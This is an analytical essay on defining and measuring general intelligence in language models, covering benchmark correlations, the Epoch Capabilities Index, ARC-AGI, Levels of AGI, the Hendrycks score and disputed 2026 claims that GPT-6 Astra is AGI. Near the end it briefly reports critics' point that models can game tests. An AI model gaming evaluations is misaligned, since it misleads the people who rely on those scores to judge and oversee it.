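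Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that improvement in one skill comes partly at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. When five tests count about equally in the first component, each model's leftover scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on one test must be below zero on at least one other. The average correlation will then be about −1/4 whatever the models are like.

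Contest maths and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school maths and short programs at 0.53, so there may be two narrower abilities under the general one. But when he removed only the effect of the release date, all ten correlations were positive. Models that were better at one of these skills than others released around the same time tended to be better at the other skills too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

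The general factor can help us compare models even if nobody knows what causes it. Because benchmarks saturate, few of them are useful for comparing GPT-4 with the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then adjusts these values together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. If two models were tested on different benchmarks, they can still be compared through other models that were tested on both.

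Invented numbers show how the scale works. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140, and a model with capability *C* is expected to score

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (C − 140))).

A model at 130 should then score about 12%, one at 140 50%, and one at 150 88%. A model at 170 should score 99.8% and one at 180 nearly the same, so this benchmark couldn't separate them, but a harder one could.

The index's units are arbitrary, so a score means nothing by itself. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A ten-point gain should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be about four doublings.

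A model's number on the index usually predicts its scores on separate benchmarks well, so the index is a reasonable tool for ranking models and checking whether progress is speeding up. This doesn't prove that the number measures something inside the model. We should expect equally good predictions if one ability produces all the scores or if laboratories improve many separate abilities at the same pace.

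The single number also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI notes that a specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field. It publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics, where a model might score 160 while its general score is 155. The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it is built from. If a developer trains a model to do well on particular tests, the index will overestimate what the model can do elsewhere.

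### Jagged profiles

Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that a person's skill at one kind of task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but an AI system's does not. For example, she writes, systems that outperform people on advanced maths problems sometimes fail at elementary-school ones. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

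This seems to contradict the studies of the general factor, but the two claims are compatible. The scores below are invented.

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model | Typical adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions | 50% | 70% | 90% | 25% |
| Planning with blocks | 10% | 20% | 30% | 80% |

Among the three models, the correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, and the first component accounts for all the variance. A model that beats another at law also beats it at planning. Yet even the strongest model is far worse at planning than an adult who knows little law. The general factor doesn't reflect this because the analyst first subtracts each test's average, which removes any sign that all the models do badly on the blocks test. GPT-4 had this kind of profile, with good exam results and poor plans.

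For the same reason, one scale may work for models and fail when it includes people. In 2024 most adults could solve the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI but could do little more than guess at the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The leading language models were much better at the science. No single ordering of difficulty fits both groups. (Reasoning models have since become good at the original ARC-AGI puzzles.)

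The best reply to Mitchell is that her claim is too strong if it concerns how models compare with each other. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others, even if release dates inflate the figures. A defender of the models can add that their abilities look "jagged" only by a human sense of what is easy. Most people can recognise a friend in a crowd but can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads, and we don't usually count this against their general intelligence.

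Much of Mitchell's point still holds despite that reply. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so one model can outscore another on every benchmark while both fail unpredictably on particular questions. A user also has only her own sense of difficulty to judge what a model can do. If she infers from its good legal answers that it can also plan a simple schedule, she can be wrong even when benchmark scores are highly correlated across models.

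Whether jaggedness counts against general ability depends on why the benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which improve together only because customers want all of them and developers work to improve each one.

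Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. But in the contingent world, a model with high scores on other tasks would have no particular advantage at a task that nobody had trained it for. Further progress could still be broad, as long as laboratories kept paying to train each skill separately.

There is a little evidence for the contingent view. In Epoch AI's own analysis, which used benchmarks from 2023 onwards, the first component explained only about half of the variance. With dozens of tests, that implies an average correlation of about 0.5, close to the figure for people. A weaker second component separated models that were better at using software over many steps from models that were better at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's. Anthropic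 had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. However, the second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

Some results fit the deep view better. Unlike GPT-4, o1-preview could reliably form acronyms from the second letters of words. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained it specifically on such acronyms, so its training for reasoning probably helped with a task outside that training.

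Epoch AI proposes testing this more directly by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen, then checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. A strong correlation would favour the deep view. But a task that seems unusual to people may be common in a model's training data, and outsiders can't check because the laboratories don't publish that data. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, so a collection of published "unusual" tests would probably make the models look more jagged than they are.

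## What verdict do definitions of general intelligence give?

Bubeck and colleagues judged GPT-4 by the 1994 definition of intelligence, under which it had some of the required abilities and lacked others. Other definitions lead to different conclusions about GPT-4. One is based on the sum of the rewards a system would earn in every possible environment, another on how efficiently it learns something new, and several on how it compares with people on a list of tasks. These definitions also lead to different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra, the much stronger model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

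### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any system, whether or not it resembled a person. They reviewed many informal definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π).

The terms have the following meanings:

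- π is the agent, which can be any system that chooses each action on the basis of everything it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
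- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.

In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices this after a while and changes the guess. An agent that can learn from experience therefore gets a higher V than one that can't.

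The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex one but only 0.1 in the others would score about 0.017. A generalist that earned 0.5 in all three would score about 0.079, nearly five times as much. Legg and Hutter give IBM's Deep Blue as an example of such a specialist. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

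Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that very simple environments dominate the sum, while the environments people care about are mostly complicated.

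Nobody can calculate Υ. To prove that a program is the shortest one for some output, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Veness tried to estimate Υ instead in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and they conceded that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

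A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The theory sets the language by choosing a "reference machine" to run the programs. A game that takes 50 bits to describe on one machine might take 30 on another with a built-in command for board games. Legg and Hutter call K "nearly independent" of this choice, because translating between machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

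Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible Υ, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if we measure Υ with a different reference machine. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that always does the same thing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. We could try to exclude such machines by requiring the reference machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine, as Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

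This definition therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-4 was highly intelligent. It sets no threshold above which a system counts as intelligent, and GPT-4 could score above or below a person depending on the choice of reference machine. With most ordinary choices, GPT-4 would presumably score higher than Deep Blue, since it can at least attempt almost any task described in text. Comparing GPT-4 with people is harder. Legg and Hutter thought people might not score very high, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing what our senses detect.

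### Efficiency in learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two people learn to play a new card game equally well, one after five hands and the other after 500, the first showed more intelligence on this definition. A fair comparison has to take into account the range of tasks, and give a system more credit for tasks very unlike its past experience and less if it needed a lot of built-in knowledge or practice.

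Legg and Hutter disagree with part of this, because they think a limit on resources is either superfluous in a definition of intelligence or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about brain size and computing power, but it is less convincing about experience. We usually think a student is less quick if she needs a hundred times as many examples as her classmates. Legg and Hutter's own formula also gives fast learners a higher score, since an agent that learns a game sooner collects more reward.

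One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. This seems fair, and it is enough to make a test of efficient learning worthwhile.

Chollet designed one such test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In a typical puzzle, the first grid of each pair might have coloured squares above a grey line, and the second might have the same squares resting on it. The solver has to work out the rule, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles require very little knowledge beyond counting and a basic grasp of objects and shapes. Each has its own rule, so a solver can't reuse an old answer.

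GPT-4 did badly on puzzles of this kind. In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested it on ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles, each about a single idea such as "above and below". People solved about 91% of them and GPT-4 about 33%. GPT-4 received the grids as text, while people saw pictures, which may explain some of the gap. But a version of GPT-4 that accepted images did worse than the text version. People averaged about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5% of a similar hidden set.

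By Chollet's standard, then, the systems of GPT-4's period were very skilled but not very intelligent. Reasoning models soon did much better. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with far more computing power. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run these tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Leading models first scored in the low single digits, but the best score passed 50% before the end of the year.

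If intelligence is defined by efficiency, accuracy alone doesn't show how intelligent a system is. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys work on these puzzles and finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The same score can represent very different achievements if one system costs a few cents per puzzle and another costs a hundred dollars.

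### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

ARC Prize replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive games in the third version of its test. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan its moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the main measure is how many actions an agent needs the first time it plays a game, compared with people. An agent beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people on average across all the private games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about half a per cent.

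Six months later, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With a different harness, which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. On 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median.

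The harness probably matters so much because the games take many moves. A player who forgot her reasoning after each move would waste actions working out the rules again from whatever record she had. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all use the same harness, while the 99.9% better shows what Astra can do with software that suits it. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the second condition doesn't seem unfair to them. But the result depends on both the model and the harness, and Astra may score much lower with different software.

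ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had also warned that a system could saturate ARC-AGI-3 without being an AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said the test measures only one part of AGI, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026).

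It also measures only part of intelligence as Chollet defines it. Counting actions shows how much experience Astra needed inside each game, but not how much it had before it started. A person who plays one of these games has seen a tiny fraction of the text and images that a leading model learns from. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, criticizes current models in general for this. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason much better. Astra's score is strong evidence that it now learns new games quickly, but much weaker evidence that the whole process that produced Astra was efficient.

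### Levels of performance and generality

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called Levels of AGI. One side of the grid is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them as defining by "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". A system is either narrow or general, and has one of five levels of performance:

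| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | at least equal to an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone |

The Go program AlphaGo is Virtuoso but narrow. A "Competent AGI" must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most of a wide range of mental tasks, but it doesn't need a body.

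Later papers disagree about where Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes an adapted version of the grid that lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini under Emerging AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also say that general systems had reached no higher than Emerging AGI by about 2024. But *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* says that, under the same framework, current systems are "Competent" narrow AI and have not reached any level of AGI.

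The first account is right. If a chatbot is as good as a typical skilled adult at a few tasks, such as writing a short essay, but much weaker at most others, it is Competent at those few tasks and Emerging overall. Emerging is a level of AGI, so in 2023 Google's researchers had a label for systems like GPT-4 that was close to Bubeck's "early (yet still incomplete) version". Unlike Bubeck's phrase, their grid also shows what such a system lacks before it reaches the next level.

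The levels are hard to apply precisely. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored somewhat above the median first-time candidate and slightly below the median of those who passed. It was therefore Competent at the exam if "skilled adults" means people who have finished law school, but not quite Competent if it means people who have qualified as lawyers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and adds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or to the choice of tests.

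According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object instead that generality should come in degrees too, and propose five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. This would help classify GPT-4, because "general" in the original grid covers both a chatbot that can only write and an agent that can also see, speak and operate a computer.

Astra is clearly above the bottom of the scale, but its published results don't show whether it is a Competent AGI. For example, the AGI Society lists OpenAI's reported scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one of automating office work. Neither score is a percentile among skilled adults. A score of 41.4% could put a system above most professionals or below nearly all of them, depending on how they would score on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge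 that existing efforts to measure AGI lack robust comparisons with people.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such labels with a number. They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. They chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI. Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the "Sparks" paper, is one of the 33 authors.

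| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has parts with their own weights. In retrieval, for instance, producing ideas and words fluently is worth 6 points and not making things up is worth 4. Both models got 4 points for fluency and none for accuracy, because they often invented facts. The zeros for storage reflect the gap that Bubeck described in 2023.

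The total depends heavily on what the list includes. GPT-4 lost all 20 points for vision and hearing because the team scored it as a text-only system. It also could not earn the 8 points for working memory that involve sounds or images, so a text-only system can score at most 72. An adult who lost her sight and hearing would lose most of the same points, but hardly anyone would conclude that she no longer had general intelligence.

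The zero for reasoning is also hard to accept. It includes zeros for deduction and planning, although GPT-4 drew nearly all logical conclusions correctly under the usual rules in Wu and colleagues' test and solved about a third of the block-stacking problems. The scoring seems to give little or no credit for abilities that a model shows only sometimes or only on easier problems. This is reasonable for identifying a finished AGI, but it makes the 27% a poor estimate of how much GPT-4 could do.

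Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are only one option and that a single total can mislead. They write that a system with 90 points and no ability to store memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Their comparison of a mind to an engine suggests a stronger objection. If the weakest part limits the whole engine, then adding up the parts is the wrong calculation, and the lowest score, which is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, would be a better guide.

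Leaving out vision, hearing and speed raises GPT-4's score to 34% (24 of 70 points) and GPT-5's to 63% (44 of 70). Changing which abilities count, or how much each one counts, changes the scores but can't put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 equals or beats it on all ten abilities.

Using these ten abilities is also open to doubt because they come from studies of people. When Ilić and Gignac looked for four similar abilities in the scores of 591 language models, the scores didn't fit the structure they expected. The list may still be a sensible statement of what an AGI should be able to do, but it is less likely to describe how abilities are organised inside a model.

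The 2025 paper came too early to include Astra, and we can't assume that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 would carry over to the other nine abilities. Based on the profile, the first thing to check is whether Astra can store new long-term memories. GPT-5 can't, and if Astra can't either, it can't score more than 90, even with full marks on everything else.

### Generality without intelligence

Another response is to stop asking whether models are intelligent. In *On the Measure of a Model* (November 2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard argue that researchers should instead measure how generally and reliably a model performs. They distinguish three assumptions behind tests of intelligence and accept only "generality", the assumption that a good system should do well at many tasks. They reject "stability", the assumption that one fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and "realism", the assumption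 that a real property called intelligence explains the results.

In their example, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first tries to make it good at all three. The second assumes that only handball and badminton are worth testing, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" but can't find one that fits all three sports, because the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that someone can aim for a versatile robot without believing in athletic intelligence. It doesn't show that athletic intelligence doesn't exist, because the third engineer's failure is an assumption of the story.

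Dhar and colleagues also compare language models' results on ARC-AGI with their results on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They find that a model that scores higher on one doesn't necessarily score higher on the other. This is a good reason not to choose a writing assistant by its ARC score, but a weaker reason to give up the concept of intelligence, because voters may care about style, length and friendliness.

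Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from a stated environment. They add a second measure because two models with the same average can fail in very different ways. Suppose that tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10. Model A solves every task up to 5 and nothing harder, while model B solves half of the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but a user can predict where A will fail. The second measure is how widely a model's successes are spread over the levels of difficulty, and a narrower spread counts as more general. A's spread is half of B's, so A is twice as general on this measure.

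The second measure, the spread, helps show whether a model fails predictably, but only alongside a measure of how much the model can do. On spread alone, a model C that solved every task at every level would count as less general than A or B, because its spread would be wider.

GPT-4 would probably have done poorly on predictability by human standards of difficulty, since it could pass a professional exam but fail to restack a few blocks. Its average score would depend on Q. It got about 74% on OpenAI's multiple-choice exams and 34% on the block problems. If Q had nine exam questions for every block problem, GPT-4 would average 70%. With the proportions reversed, it would average 38%.

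Majumdar (2026) concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. "Human-level" doesn't supply these details, since people are good mainly at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mixture of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. If success is scored from 0 to 1, however, this can happen only to systems already close to the threshold, because changing 1% of the mixture changes the average score by at most one percentage point.

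Someone still has to choose Q, the list of tasks, and people will choose it according to what they want from AI. Stating the list is better than leaving the choice unstated, because critics can see the tasks and object to them. But the proposal can't settle a dispute between people who care about different tasks.

### The "AGI era"

Public claims about Astra in September 2026 specified none of this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and said in another interview that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society observed that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

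OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value is a strange threshold for intelligence, since it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Evidence that OpenAI's definition has been met is also missing. When Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to a later version of Astra, the model did not meet Epoch's standard for employees. One institute's tasks are a small sample, but a claim about most valuable work requires tests across many occupations, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 can't replace them.

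OpenAI's strongest result that month was a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It adds little to the case for Astra, because a more capable, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society points out that when several systems demonstrate a set of abilities, no single system necessarily has them all. This matters especially for generality, because a group of specialised systems can cover many tasks even if none of them is general.

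Others think AGI arrived much earlier. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived with language. Musser adds that generality doesn't depend on the level of intelligence, so the first large language models could be general even though they wrote poorly. On this view, GPT-4 and much weaker models were all AGI. The position is consistent, but it makes "AGI" a much smaller achievement than most people take the term to mean.

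Some of the people choosing a definition have money at stake. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a partnership agreement under which Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI that OpenAI developed. Leaked documents reportedly set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 had already achieved a form of AGI. Under such an agreement, classifying a model as AGI can make it worth more to one company and less to the other.

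Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed a more testable standard. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their choice of tasks is as open to dispute as any other, but they made it before anyone knew how Astra would perform.

The table sets out what each definition implies. The last column is about Astra except where it names another model.

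| Definition | What it requires | GPT-4 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | High reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | No verdict, because nobody can compute the score | No verdict, for the same reason |
| Chollet | Learning new skills efficiently | Weak: about 33% on ConceptARC, where people got 91% | Strong on new games, with 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness; ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI |
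| Levels of AGI | A given percentile of skilled adults across most mental tasks | Emerging AGI | At least Emerging; Competent is possible but unproven |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | 27%, so not AGI | GPT-5 scored 57%; the paper doesn't cover Astra |
| Dhar and colleagues | Broad, predictable success on a stated set of tasks | Depends on the tasks: good on exams, poor on planning | Much better on many tests, but still depends on the tasks |
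| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No | Not shown |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Doing an open-ended range of tasks without specific training | Yes | Yes |

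## Can general intelligence be inferred from performance alone?

Whichever definition of general intelligence we choose, we need evidence that a system meets it. With people, the evidence is nearly always what they say and do. Two groups of researchers, one in 2023 and the other in 2026, used the same kind of evidence to conclude that language models have general intelligence. Their critics mostly accept that the models do well on tests but deny that the conclusion follows.

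### The case for the models of 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for new kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect later generations to see the language models of 2023 in the same way.

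They list five ways in which the models were general: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages, and "instructability", the ability to take on a new task from the prompt alone. Their argument relies mostly on instructability. An older translation program could only translate, but a language model can attempt anything a user can describe. In one of their examples, a user makes up the term "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and asks for some. "Give" and "take" would be a correct answer.

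They give less weight to exam scores, pointing out that models could pass law and medical exams without being fit to practise, because developers often tune the training narrowly to the kinds of question asked. But they also claim that the models performed competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and that someone can score.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and Ernest Davis called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim obviously false. The models of that year couldn't reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, and they couldn't competently cross-examine a hostile witness. GPT-4's multiplication results support this. Some of these examples are weaker now, because models with tools can multiply, but they did refute the claim as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had stated it.

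Marcus and Davis also object that versatility isn't intelligence. The World Wide Web began as a way to share scientific papers and is now also used for shopping, but nobody calls it an AGI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an online shop works only once somebody has written its software, while a language model needs only a description of the task. Their point about training data is harder to answer, because outsiders couldn't tell which tasks were new to a model. GPT-4's results on familiar tasks with changed rules indicate that it could handle new tasks, but less well than its usual scores suggested.

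Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also reject as prescriptive the criticism that an AGI must work in a certain way, for instance by manipulating symbols according to logical rules. If a system can pass a test without being intelligent, they say, we should improve the test, not add a rule about how to build the system. On this view, performance alone is enough if the tests are good. According to the Poggio Lab at MIT, Agüera y Arcas has since argued in a 2025 book that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. This would explain why a system that predicts text should be intelligent, whereas the 2023 essay relied on what such systems could do.

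### The argument in Nature

In February 2026 four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and computer science made a more careful case about the models of that time. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The passages in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and other discussions show how the argument runs:

1. People are the clearest example of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. The difference is one of breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance in each).
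2. We credit other people with general intelligence because of their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. We don't look inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
4. The best current models supply more of this evidence than we ask of any individual person.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of the evidence, so the models have it.

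The last step is an inference to the best explanation: we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for all our observations. A driver who sees wet roads, dripping trees and people with umbrellas infers that it has rained, because a street-cleaning lorry could explain the roads but not the umbrellas.

Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
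- The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models meet the Turing-test and expert tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier for general intelligence, since hardly any person meets it, and they don't require a model to be perfect, master every field or think as people do.

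GPT-4 clearly met the Turing-test tier as Johnson describes it, even though people did better than it in actual Turing tests. It did not meet the expert tier. Although it scored in the top 1% on a biology olympiad semifinal, it did no better than random guessing on the AMC 10 maths contest and scored below the 5th percentile on Codeforces.

It is less obvious that the argument makes GPT-4 generally intelligent, since Chen and colleagues write about current models. They say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than those models provide. If basic literacy and conversation are enough for a person, and the same standard applies to machines, GPT-4 qualified in 2023. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini similarly thought the claim had been true for "more than two years", which goes back to when GPT-4 was among the leading models. He was responding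 to the Nature article in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*

That consequence reveals a weakness in the argument. Conversation is good evidence of a person's intelligence because certain abilities go together in people. They didn't in GPT-4, which conversed well but planned poorly and remembered nothing from one session to the next. The same conversation therefore supports a weaker conclusion about GPT-4 than about a person, so asking for more evidence from GPT-4 isn't necessarily biased.

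How much each additional success adds to the evidence for general intelligence depends on the rival explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with general intelligence is sure to pass all ten tests, while a model without it has a two-thirds chance of passing each one. If those chances are independent, the weaker model passes all ten only 1.7% of the time, since (2/3)¹⁰ is about 0.017. Ten passes then favour general intelligence by about 58 to 1. But suppose instead that the weaker model passes all ten tests if its developers trained it on material close to them, and none otherwise, and that there is a two-thirds chance they did. Ten passes then favour general intelligence by only 1.5 to 1, the same as one pass. A long list of successes is much more convincing if the tests rule out different rival explanations.

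The Nature article defines a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the "cognitive tasks" that people can. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that this definition undermines the article's argument, whatever the evidence. He objects that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", and that it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite, which looks similar.

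The example also supports the other side. People could distinguish gold from pyrite long before they knew about atomic structure, because pyrite is lighter and shatters under a hammer. In effect, they improved the test, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend. Feser can rightly reply that these tests only help us recognise gold and that something else makes it gold, but further tests can still give us good reason to believe we have found it.

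### Is success on tasks enough?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the article in Nature and published a longer version online. Their four main points in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* are that success on tasks isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence, that developers and models can game tests, that different processes can produce similar outputs, and that AI's economic effects are small.

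Critics say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that recent claims have replaced this with success on well-known tasks. They are right that a system can score high on a fixed set of tasks and fail at everything else. But flexible competence is also a kind of performance, so their objection is to the choice of tests, not to relying on tests. Later results have weakened this objection. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games without instructions on ARC-AGI-3, which is the kind of evidence the critics said was missing, although the games were small and the score depended on the harness.

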